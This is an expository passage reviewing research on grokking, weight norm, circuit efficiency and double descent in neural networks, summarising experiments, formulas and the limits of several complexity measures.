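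### The same rule with more neurons

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, provide the most direct evidence that generalisation does not require few neurons. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They estimated the number of neurons in use in the first layer as

(Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. If ten neurons have equal outgoing weights and the others have none, the result is 10.

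With ordinary training, the number of neurons in use was about 255 when the network first fitted the training set and between 151 and 172 when test accuracy reached 95%. The parity networks showed a similar but much larger fall. Sager and colleagues then changed the training so that every neuron in the layer received a gradient of the same size. These networks learned the same Fourier solution but ended with about 254 neurons in use, compared with 154 after ordinary training. Their test accuracy was slightly lower, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, 2,046 were in use with equal gradients and 332 with ordinary training.

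A network with 254 neurons in use may not need all of them. The formula measures how evenly the outgoing weights are spread, whereas effective sparsity measures how many neurons must be kept to reproduce the predictions. Networks with evenly spread weights coped better when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random, but those with concentrated weights could lose more neurons when the researchers chose which to prune. Measures that include the neurons' activity also rose with equal gradients, but did not come as close to the maximum. Sager and colleagues found a similar spread on sparse parity, where their networks generalised without a delay.

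Other recent studies still find that sparsity and grokking often occur together. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses a standard physical model of magnetism, reports that many neurons became inactive while a network grokked, especially in the deeper layers. In a case where sparsity did not change, the network did not grok. These findings agree with the parity results but do not show which causes the other, sparsity or grokking.

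The delay can depend on the optimiser. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that ordinary gradient descent plateaued for a long time on several parity tasks, including the parity of three hidden bits out of 100, while a modified version sped up grokking. An explanation of the delay therefore has to account for how the optimiser changes the weights during training as well as how many neurons the final solution uses.

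Leon (2026) again used the parity of three bits out of 40, and added several mechanisms to the network, in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*. The most helpful was homeostasis, which makes a neuron harder to activate if it responds to too many examples and easier to activate if it responds to too few. This is meant to stop a few neurons from staying active while many are inactive. Removing connections during training was the second most helpful. On this task, generalisation benefited from both sparser connections and keeping more neurons in use.

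## Weight norm, circuit efficiency and weight spectra

The weight norm, usually the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures how large a network's weights are, which a count of neurons ignores. Weight decay reduces this norm during training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use it to explain why networks grok. They argue that storing answers takes more weight norm as the training set grows, while implementing a rule takes a fixed amount, so weight decay favours the rule once the training set is large enough.

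### Circuit efficiency

A circuit here is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, the scores that the network converts into a probability for each answer. One network can contain both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and their logits are added together. The more efficient circuit is the one that needs less weight norm to produce logits of a given size.

A network that gets every training example right can still lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits, which makes it more confident in the right answers. This usually requires larger weights, but weight decay shrinks them, and training settles where the two effects balance. Moving norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one then lowers the sum of the loss and the weight-decay penalty. On this account, the memorising circuit comes first because the network learns it faster. The generalising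 circuit grows more slowly but gradually comes to hold most of the norm, much as a few neurons did in Merrill and colleagues' parity networks, and test accuracy then rises.

How completely the efficient circuit takes over depends on how logits grow with the weights. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ. For circuits with identical logits on the training set, Varma and colleagues prove that only the most efficient one survives if κ is at least 2. If κ is below 2, each circuit keeps a strength proportional to

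P^(−2κ/(2−κ)),

where P is the norm it needs for logits of a standard size. With κ = 1.2 and a memorising circuit that needs twice as much norm, the generalising circuit ends up eight times as strong.

They used these values in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, and training adjusted only each table's strength. Test loss fell after a delay, as in grokking. It never fell when the generalising table was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables grew equally fast.

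The simulation assumes that the rule is more efficient. Varma and colleagues explain why it should be by considering what happens when the training set gains one example. A generalising circuit already gets the new example right, so its weights can stay the same, whereas a memorising circuit probably gets it wrong and needs more norm to store it. Memorising is presumably more efficient for a handful of examples, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The strength of weight decay should not affect this size, because it does not change which circuit needs less norm.

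### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. They measured the efficiency of memorising alone by training networks on random labels. To measure the efficiency of the rule alone, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the logits' size came from the Fourier solution. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm when trained on more examples, but the generalising networks did not.

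Efficiency also varied a great deal between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones. A single network's norm and logits are therefore not enough to tell whether it memorises or generalises.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient and the network should return to it. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table, then continued on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy fell close to zero on the smallest subsets. It dropped from high to low over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves were almost identical for different strengths of weight decay. Ordinary forgetting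 usually happens when a network learns something new, but these subsets contained only examples from the first training set. Ungrokking also occurred on other modular and permutation tasks, mostly regardless of the strength of weight decay.

Near the critical training-set size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might keep both and reach only middling test accuracy, an outcome called semi-grokking. To look for it, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, with ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended at middling accuracy. Many others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy remained at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100% as the norm suddenly dropped, perhaps because the network had found a more efficient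 version of the rule. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory was also consistent with networks keeping only one circuit.

The two experiments give different critical sizes. Some networks trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. Both estimates are at least 20 times the 39 pairs at which the Python program for modular addition starts to give a shorter two-part code than the table of answers. Compared with storing answers, implementing the rule seems to be much less efficient in a transformer's weights than in Python.

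### Weight norm as a description length

Weight norm corresponds exactly to a description length under one particular code. Suppose the sender rounds every weight to the same precision δ and chooses the codewords as if the weights followed a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ. If δ is small, a weight w takes about

w²/(2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π)/δ)

nats. The second term is the same for every weight. For two networks with the same number of weights, the difference in description length is therefore the difference in their squared norms, divided by 2σ². If we add the nats needed for the training labels, the total is the training loss plus a weight-decay penalty, up to scaling and a constant. Training with such a penalty thus minimises a two-part code.

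The correspondence requires both networks to use the same precision. If memorising needs more precise weights, as Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues' rounding experiments suggest, this code leaves out the extra digits. It also doesn't account for patterns among the weights. A matrix of ones has the same norm as a matrix of random signs of the same size, but describing the random signs takes one bit per entry, while describing the ones takes almost no bits.

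The norm also depends on how a network computes a function. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 computes 6x with a squared norm of 13. With weights of 60 and 0.1, it computes the same function with a squared norm of about 3,600. Similarly, a deep linear network can compute the same linear map at any norm above a minimum, while its linear mapping number stays at 1. *Omnigrok* (Liu et al.) adds that a network can contain useless non-zero weights, which raise the norm without affecting the output.

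Weight decay removes some of this freedom. In the example, it pushes both weights towards √6, which gives the smallest squared norm, 12. That minimum is a property of the function, but a trained network may not reach it.

### The starting norm

*Omnigrok* attributes grokking to a network starting with too large a weight norm. Liu and colleagues trained networks at different fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and compared the final losses. On small datasets, the curve of training loss against norm was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero above a certain value. The test loss curve was U-shaped, lowest in a middle range of norms and higher on both sides. A network that starts above this range fits its training data quickly but generalises only after its norm has shrunk.

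If weight decay of strength γ is the only thing that shrinks the weights, the norm falls in proportion to e^(−γt). Getting from a starting norm w₀ to the norm w_c at which networks generalise takes

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ,

so halving weight decay doubles the delay. Liu and colleagues confirmed this with a small network that learned to imitate another from 100 examples. Starting from twice the usual norm, it took equally long to fit the training data at every strength of weight decay, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to that strength. From half the usual norm, it generalised quickly even without weight decay.

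Liu and colleagues needed unusual conditions to induce grokking on ordinary data. For handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. With 1,000 film reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted the training set within 100 steps but began to generalise only at around step 1,000.

Networks learning arithmetic grok from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues explain that the weight norm rises while these networks memorise, and that a good internal representation of the numbers lowers the norm they need. For addition with p numbers, the later layers must distinguish on the order of p cases if the representation is good and p² if it is random. This resembles the efficiency argument, in which storing separate answers also requires a larger norm. Keeping the norm small throughout training almost eliminated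 the delay between memorisation and generalisation.

### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, which neither account fully explains. In *Omnigrok* itself, a network that predicted a property of molecules started from three times the usual norm and trained without weight decay, and its test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. Mehendale and Chopra's network with one hidden layer also grokked without weight decay.

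*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence against the norm account. Golechha found grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. Notsawo and colleagues induced grokking by regularising towards sparse or low-rank weights, and the norm often grew as the networks generalised. Lyle and colleagues attribute the transition to the size of the weights relative to the size of each update, not to the norm alone.

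Varma and colleagues concede only that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has a weaker effect in the same direction as weight decay and that the two effects add up, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay. They cite a result by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li that gradient descent maximises the margin in a certain class of networks. This could reconcile circuit efficiency with a rising norm, because logits can grow faster than the weights that produce them. But the result concerns losses such as cross-entropy, which always fall when correct logits grow. Their reply does not cover the molecule network, which predicts a number, so larger outputs are not better.

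Truong and colleagues argue more narrowly that the norm controls how long grokking takes when the norm sets the scale of the network's outputs. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59. With ordinary weight decay, the networks grokked when the norm had fallen to about 55. This value varied by only 1–2% when the share of the table used for training ranged from 30% to 65%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar regularity, with a spread of 14.5% across five networks, and interprets it as a threshold below which the generalising solution becomes accessible.

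To test for a threshold, Truong and colleagues waited until the networks had memorised, then rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. The table shows the results for 16 seeds at each norm.

| Norm held at | Relative to the usual norm at grokking | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

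Networks grokked at all four norms. The delay roughly tripled with each of the first two increases in norm and grew somewhat less with the third. No network at the highest norm grokked before step 20,000, so a high norm would have appeared to prevent grokking in an experiment that ended earlier.

The experiment also shows that the norm does not distinguish memorising from generalising solutions, at least in these networks. At a norm of 71, a network memorises for tens of thousands of steps and then generalises without a change in norm. Its efficiency can still change, because a circuit that produces larger logits from the same norm lowers the training loss.

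When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the delay before grokking stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting with smaller weights did not speed up grokking, because the norm returned to its usual path. Holding the norm low did speed it up, but no more than stronger weight decay did.

LayerNorm weakened the effect because it decouples the size of the outputs from the size of most weights. In an attention model without LayerNorm, the delay again grew exponentially with the norm, about twice as steeply as in the first network. Lowering the norm helps only up to a point. On addition modulo 31, networks held at 0.85 of the usual norm memorised the training data but did not grok within the training budget.

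### How long grokking takes

In Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, dataset size has the steepest effect on grokking time. The study covers 384 configurations of networks with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. For these, Kataria fitted

T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

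where T is the number of steps to 95% test accuracy, H the width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ here the weight decay. Doubling the training data makes grokking about four times as fast, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula explains 73% of the variance in log T.

Whether dataset size is the strongest factor depends on how one compares factors. Over the ranges tested, the formula gives about an 11-fold drop in grokking time when the data fraction rises from 30% to 97%, and about a 9-fold drop when weight decay rises from 0.1 to 3. But weight decay had the stronger rank correlation with grokking time, at −0.52 compared with −0.41 for dataset size. The fit also leaves out runs that never grokked, which were most common with weak weight decay. Fewer than 60% of configurations grokked at a weight decay of 0.1, compared with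 nearly all at 1 or above.

Kataria conjectures that weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalisation however long training lasts. The experiments ran for at most 150,000 steps, so they cannot establish this, and Truong and colleagues' high-norm networks show that a long delay in generalising can look like a failure to generalise. The power law also does not cover training sets near the critical size. The smallest training set for addition, 30% of all pairs, contains about 3,800 pairs. This is nearly twice the largest size in the semi-grokking experiment, where networks sometimes took millions of epochs to generalise.

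Kataria also tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. The norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would grok, but networks whose norm shrank faster tended to grok earlier.

The circuit efficiency explanation assumes that networks learn to memorise faster than they learn the rule. Song and Ye (2026) found in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that whether this holds depends on the size of the network. They trained small transformers on half the table for modular division and counted the epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same transformers on the same number of random labels.

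Their transformers could store about 0.785 bits of random labels per parameter. The memorisation time followed

T_mem ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f),

where f is the share of this capacity that the labels take up. For division modulo 113, the labels take about 43,000 bits. By the formula, a transformer with 220,000 parameters needs about 190 epochs to memorise them, and one with 550,000 needs about 37.

The time to learn the rule fell less steeply with model size than the time to memorise the training set. Small transformers therefore learned the rule first and showed no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise, while larger ones memorised first and grokked. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking became consistent, but was not the same. From their fits, Song and Ye predicted that no transformer would grok consistently for primes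 above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten seeds.

The two times are not fully independent, because a network may also memorise while it learns the rule. Still, the results show that a network with room to store the answers will not necessarily store them. Whether it first memorises the answers or learns the rule depends on the speed of each process, which description length does not measure.

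### Late collapse and the spectra of weights

Very long training can undo generalisation even on a fixed training set. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits, with enlarged starting weights, squared error and no weight decay. The network memorised the images and later generalised while its weight norm kept rising, and test accuracy peaked at about one million steps. By ten million steps, test accuracy had dropped to about 50%, although training accuracy was still perfect. The test accuracy of a transformer trained on modular addition fell from 97% to 68%. Both final accuracies are above chance, which is 10% for the digits and about 1% for the addition task, although the abstract describes both as falling to chance.

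Prakash and Martin looked for the collapse in the spectrum of each weight matrix W. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W, up to scaling. In a random matrix, these eigenvalues lie within a predictable band. In trained networks, a tail of larger eigenvalues usually extends beyond the band, and the density of eigenvalues of size s in the tail falls roughly as s^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The exponent describes only the tail, unlike the spectral entropy that DeMoss and colleagues penalised. According to Prakash and Martin's theory, layers generalise best when α is about 2 and overfit when it is lower.

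For their second measure, they first shuffle the entries of the matrix at random. This destroys any pattern in their arrangement, so the eigenvalues should return to the band for random matrices. They call an eigenvalue that stays far above this band a correlation trap. A few extremely large weights can cause one, because shuffling moves them without making them smaller.

| Stage of the digit network | Steps | Average exponent | Traps in first layer | Traps in second layer |
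|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | about 100,000 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best test accuracy | about 1 million | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After the collapse | about 10 million | 1.1 | 7.5 | 1 |

They compared these measures with four others, which followed memorisation and grokking but did not clearly identify the collapse:

- the weight norm
- the share of inactive neurons, which kept rising
- an entropy of the absolute weights
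- the change in the network's predictions after setting 10% of its weights to zero, which stayed fairly flat until late in training

They did not test compressed size, the linear mapping number or the local learning coefficient.

The spectral measures also need careful interpretation. In the digit network, the exponent fell below 2 only after test accuracy had dropped, and in the addition network it rose after the peak. Traps appeared in both collapses. They are a warning sign, but they don't prove that a network has stopped generalising. A digit network with a weight decay of 0.01 had two traps in its first layer and one in its second, although its test accuracy slipped only slightly.

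The collapse shows that a solution found later in training does not always generalise better. The circuit efficiency theory does not predict the collapse, because the training set did not shrink as it does in ungrokking. But the theory assumes weight decay, and a small amount of weight decay largely prevented the collapse in the digit network. Networks may keep a simple solution only while something in training continues to penalise complicated ones.

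It is less clear whether the collapsed network is more complex. Its first layer developed patterns shaped like individual digits, which Prakash and Martin interpret as memorised training examples. Storing examples should lengthen the description, but a matrix dominated by a few very large weights can be easy to compress, so the collapsed network could have a shorter description than the network that generalised. Coarse-graining and compressing the weights from before and after the collapse would test this.

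## Double descent and the count of parameters

The number of parameters is the simplest measure of a model's complexity, and it fails most clearly in double descent, where test error rises to a peak and then falls again as models grow. If the models past the peak are simpler by a better measure, the old rule that simple models generalise well still holds, and only the parameter count is wrong. Researchers have tried several other measures, including effective parameters, a description length for linear models and the number of bits a network has stored.

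### Why the error peaks

Belkin and colleagues found double descent in the digit network, where test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, and also in linear regression and decision trees. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) repeated the regression and tree experiments on 10,000 MNIST digits.

The regression first turns each image into random features, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the pixels. It then chooses a weight for each feature to minimise the squared error on the labels. Up to 10,000 features, one set of weights fits best. Beyond that, infinitely many sets fit every label exactly, and the regression uses the one with the smallest norm. Test error peaks at 10,000 features, where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples.

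An example with two training points shows why. Suppose the right answer is always 1, but noise has made the labels 1 and 1.2. The first point has features (1, 0, 0) and the second has features (1, 0.1, 1). The table shows the predictions for a new point with features (1, 1, 1).

| Parameters | Weights | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 0.02, 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.22 |

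With one parameter, the model fits the average of the two labels, but with two it must match both labels exactly. The points differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so fitting a difference of 0.2 in the labels takes a weight of 2 on that feature, which magnifies the noise in the prediction at the new point. With three parameters, a weight of 0.2 on the third feature can fit the same difference, and the smallest-norm solution uses that feature. The error peaks at two parameters because only one exact fit exists there, and the model must use it even if its weights are extreme.

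The peak in this example also needs noise. If both labels were 1, the two-parameter fit would have weights of 1 and 0 and make no error.

The same thing happens on average in larger problems. If n examples have d independent, normally distributed features, label noise adds an expected test error of

d/(n − d − 1) × the noise variance when d is below n − 1, and

n/(d − n − 1) × the noise variance when d is above n + 1.

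With 100 examples, the factor is about 1 for 50 features, 10 for 90, 11 for 110, 1 for 200 and 0.1 for 1,000.

### Effective parameters

Curth and colleagues argue that Belkin and colleagues' curves join two different ways of adding parameters. Decision trees, which sort examples into leaves and predict the average label in each leaf, show this most clearly. The first part of the curve comes from adding leaves to a single tree. Once every leaf contains only one kind of label, the tree cannot grow further, so the second part comes from averaging more and more full-grown trees. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gives an ordinary curve, in which test error falls and may then rise, while adding trees of a fixed size only lowers the error. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

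Linear regression has a similar switch, although it is harder to see. Curth and colleagues prove that, with n training examples, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to finding n directions from the inputs alone and then fitting n weights to the labels. With 10,000 examples, the number of fitted weights therefore stays at 10,000 once there are more features than that, and further features only improve the directions. Curth and colleagues produced several peaks by alternating between adding fitted weights and adding features. A second descent could also occur in models that never fitted the training data exactly. A peak can therefore occur where the number of parameters doesn't equal the number of examples, but in ordinary least squares the switch happens automatically where they are equal.

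To compare all these models on one scale, they count effective parameters. Each method's prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the training labels,

f(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ,

and the effective number of parameters on a set of inputs is

n × the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over those inputs.

A method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so it has n/k effective parameters. On the training inputs, ordinary least squares has as many effective parameters as actual parameters until the actual number reaches n.

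In the example with two training points, the two-parameter model predicts 10y₂ − 9y₁ at the new point, so it has 2 × (100 + 81), or 362, effective parameters there. The one-parameter model has 1 and the three-parameter model about 2.4. If we order the models by this count, the errors rise from 0.1 to 0.22 to 2. The counts on the training points are 1, 2 and 2, which do not distinguish the two-parameter model from the three-parameter model, because a model that fits exactly returns each point's own label.

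Curth and colleagues found the same pattern in regression, trees and boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The count on test inputs fell after the switch, and test error plotted against that count followed a single U-shaped curve.

Part of this agreement follows from the definition. If the label noise has a fixed variance, the variance of the prediction equals the noise variance times the sum of the squared label weights, and it is one component of the test error. Not every measure of complexity shows this agreement. Curth and colleagues point out that a count based on the curvature of the training loss does not fall past the peak in linear regression. They also cite work showing that Rademacher complexity is no lower for a forest than for a single tree.

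Extending the count to neural networks requires an approximation, because their predictions are not simple weighted sums of labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, approximate each training step separately. One small step changes the output almost linearly, and with squared loss this change depends linearly on the labels. Adding up the changes gives the final prediction as a weighted sum of the labels, plus a part that comes from the random starting weights. With small learning rates, this stepwise approximation was far more accurate than a single linear approximation around the starting weights.

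They trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Past the peak, the count on training inputs kept rising with width, while the count on test inputs fell. A wider network can therefore depend more on individual labels when it reproduces its training examples, but less when it classifies new ones.

They also followed the count during grokking in two networks that are hard to reconcile in terms of weight norm. One was a digit classifier that started from enlarged weights, and earlier work attributed its grokking to a shrinking norm. The other learned a polynomial, and earlier work had found that its norm grew. In both, the counts on training and test inputs diverged as test error improved after the network had fitted its training data. In further runs, the counts diverged later in networks that generalised later. When the digit network started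 from weights of ordinary size, it generalised in about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters.

The method needs test inputs but no test labels, which is an advantage over tracking the test loss. But it requires the gradient for every training and test example at every training step, so it cannot score a finished network from its weights alone. Jeffares and colleagues demonstrated it only with squared loss and a single output, and not on modular arithmetic. The count measures how strongly predictions depend on individual labels, not description length, and a model with two weights can have a count of 362.

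### A description length for linear models

The classical MDL complexity of a model with d parameters is (d/2) log n, which is again mostly a parameter count. Normalised maximum likelihood, a more refined code, divides the probability that the best-fitting model gives to the observed labels by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for every possible set of labels. With more parameters than examples, a linear model can fit any labels perfectly, so this sum is infinite and the code does not exist.

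Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, avoid this problem with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights to the least-squares fit. They allow a different penalty for each direction in the space of features. The complexity is the expected number of extra bits, compared with a code that knows the true source, plus the bits for the penalties. Divided by the number of examples, it comes to

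(1/2n) Σ log(ρᵢ + σ²/wᵢ²),

where the sum runs over n or d directions, whichever is fewer. Here ρᵢ is an eigenvalue of XᵀX, which measures how much the inputs vary along direction i, wᵢ is the true weight in that direction, and σ² is the noise variance.

Excluding the bits for the penalties, each direction adds ½ log₂(1 + ρᵢwᵢ²/σ²) bits to the description of the whole dataset. A direction whose signal is 15 times as strong as the noise adds 2 bits, while one whose signal is a tenth as strong as the noise adds 0.07 bits. A parameter therefore adds little to the complexity if the data cannot determine its value.

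In simulations with 200 examples and features of similar variance, the complexity grew roughly linearly up to 200 features. Beyond that, no more directions enter the sum, and only the existing terms grow. The total then grows logarithmically with the number of features, so each doubling eventually adds about half a bit per example.

This complexity doesn't peak at d = n, but it doesn't fall afterwards. It removes the reason to expect very large models to do very badly, but doesn't explain why their error falls. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that double descent may result from a poor choice of estimator. The example with two training points supports this. Adding 0.1 times the squared weights to the two-parameter objective lowers the error from 2 to 0.19, so most of the peak disappears once the fit no longer has to be exact.

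Dwivedi and colleagues also prove that the extra bits bound the error of the best ridge fit, but only when that error is measured against noise-free labels at the training inputs, whereas double descent concerns new inputs. Curth and colleagues point out that models that fit the training data exactly cannot show a second descent on the training inputs, because they all return the same noisy labels there. The formula also requires the true weights, so Dwivedi and colleagues developed a practical version that uses only the data. In their experiments, it chose ridge penalties about as well as cross-validation.

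### How many bits a network can store

A network's capacity in bits provides another replacement for the parameter count. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, say that a model has memorised a text to the extent that the model helps to compress it. To separate memorising from generalising, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. The memorised information in a text x is

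H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model),

where H is the length of the shortest description. They estimate the first term from the probability that the reference gives the text, and the second from whichever model gives the higher probability. If the reference needs 100 bits and the trained model needs 60, the model has memorised 40 bits. If the trained model needs 120, it has memorised none. A model that can work out 2¹⁰⁰ gets no credit for memorising the answer if the reference can work it out too.

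To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The number of memorised bits rose with dataset size, then levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the bits in a weight therefore do not store data, as DeMoss and colleagues also concluded from compression. These figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could hold, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

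One of the transformers had 6.86 million parameters and stored about 25.1 million bits at 16-bit precision, or 3.65 bits per parameter. That is enough for about 35,700 of the random sequences. Ordinary text is more predictable. If the reference needed 4 bits per token for it, a 64-token passage would take 256 bits, and the network would be full after about 98,000 passages.

Morris and colleagues then trained networks on passages of web text with duplicates removed. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the network's capacity and fell quickly once the information exceeded that capacity, typically at around 100,000 passages. They suggest that a network that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this makes it generalise.

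This explains one side of the peak. Morris and colleagues increased the amount of data, and test loss fell when the networks became too small to store it all. In Belkin and colleagues' second descent, test error falls as the models grow beyond the size needed to fit all the data, so running out of capacity cannot explain it. The regression formula shows why error can fall on both sides of the peak. With 100 features, the noise factor rises from 1 to 10 as the number of examples increases from 50 to 90, and returns to 1 at 200.

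Reaching full capacity also cannot explain grokking in modular addition. Morris and colleagues use "grokking" for the improvement that begins when capacity is full, but the networks that grokked modular addition were far from full. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights could store roughly 800,000 bits, while its training answers take 17,400. Even at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, it could store the answers ten times over.

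Morris and colleagues' definition of memorising also fails on modular addition if the reference model applies the rule. Such a model gives every right answer a probability of 1, so the answers take 0 bits to encode and no network can score above zero for memorisation, even one that has stored every training pair. The definition works better for language, where no reference model predicts the text perfectly. On the larger text datasets, models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, and Morris and colleagues conclude that those completions came from generalisation.

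### Grokking and double descent as one process

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that both phenomena come from patterns that networks learn at different speeds. A fast heuristic generalises well, a somewhat slower pattern overfits, and a still slower one generalises well and eventually takes over. In their model, the share of training examples that a pattern classifies correctly at time t is

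p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b))),

where γ is the final share, α is the learning speed and b is the time of the steepest rise. Changing only γ for the heuristic and the slow pattern turns a double-descent curve into a grokking curve.

The model assumes that the slow pattern takes over, without deriving it. Suppose the overfitting pattern and the slow pattern both fit every training example, but only the slow one works on new examples. The model's test accuracy is then the average of the two patterns' accuracies, or 50%. It reaches 100% only if we also assume that the slow pattern is "preferred", meaning that it decides every case when both apply. Circuit efficiency or a shorter description could explain this preference, but any other reason for it would produce the same curves.

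If grokking and double descent share a cause, grokking should appear with increasing model size as well as with training time. Davies and colleagues trained transformers of increasing width on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply around the width at which the networks could fit the training set, and then fell again. But this peak seems to depend on the training settings, because Song and Ye's small transformers generalised without a delay. For several primes, the smallest transformer that did so had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to memorise the answers, so it had apparently learned a solution with a shorter description than a table of those answers.

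How closely a single training run resembles double descent depends on what one plots. Early in training, Davies and colleagues' network learned that 0 divided by anything is 0. This rule covers 1 in 97 input pairs, so it can raise test accuracy from about 1% to about 2%. Accuracy on the other pairs then fell below chance as the network overfitted. This produced a small double descent in accuracy on a logarithmic scale and a more pronounced one in the loss.

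Cross-entropy can rise sharply without many more wrong answers. A network that guesses evenly among 97 answers is nearly always wrong and has a loss of 4.6 nats. If it becomes confident in wrong answers and gives the right one a probability of one in a million, its loss rises to 13.8 nats. Any network that memorises confidently and later groks can produce such a hump in its loss, so the hump is weak evidence of a shared cause.

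De Mello Koch and Ghosh base their case on timing. They trained two-layer transformers without weight decay on division modulo 96 and on composition in S₅, the group of 120 reorderings of five objects. During training, they tracked the mutual information between the input X and the activations T of a hidden layer,

I(T; X) = H(X) − H(X | T),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the input and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. It rose while the networks fitted their training data and fell while they generalised. For division, it turned at around 5,000 steps, when training error reached zero and the second descent began, and it settled at around 100,000 steps, when test accuracy reached its maximum. For S₅, the turn came at around 100,000 steps and again matched the start of the second descent. The timing was similar in both layers. De Mello Koch and Ghosh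 interpret the fall as a phase of compression, in which the network discards details of the input that it does not need, and propose mutual information as a measure of progress.

It is unclear what de Mello Koch and Ghosh's measure captures. A trained network's activations are a fixed function of its input, so unless two inputs produce exactly the same activations, the activations identify the input and I(T; X) equals H(X). For the full S₅ table of 14,400 pairs, that is 13.8 bits throughout training. A measured fall in I(T; X) can therefore come from the way an estimator groups similar activations, and they do not specify which estimator they used. They also do not compare their results with a network that memorised and never generalised. A phase of steady compression would also not explain why the linear mapping number rose again on XOR after the network had generalised.

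There are also reasons to distinguish grokking from double descent. Power and colleagues did so because grokking networks generalise long after they have fitted the training data. Davies and colleagues note that weight decay limits capacity in double-descent experiments and can stop a network from learning slow patterns, while in grokking it speeds up generalisation. They speculate that it does so by hindering memorisation.

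Label noise may be the more important difference. Double descent is strongest when some labels are wrong, while most grokking experiments use only correct labels. In those experiments, the rule gives the same answers that the network memorised, so the network can switch to the rule without raising its training loss. A network trained on some wrong labels has to keep those labels memorised to fit its training set.

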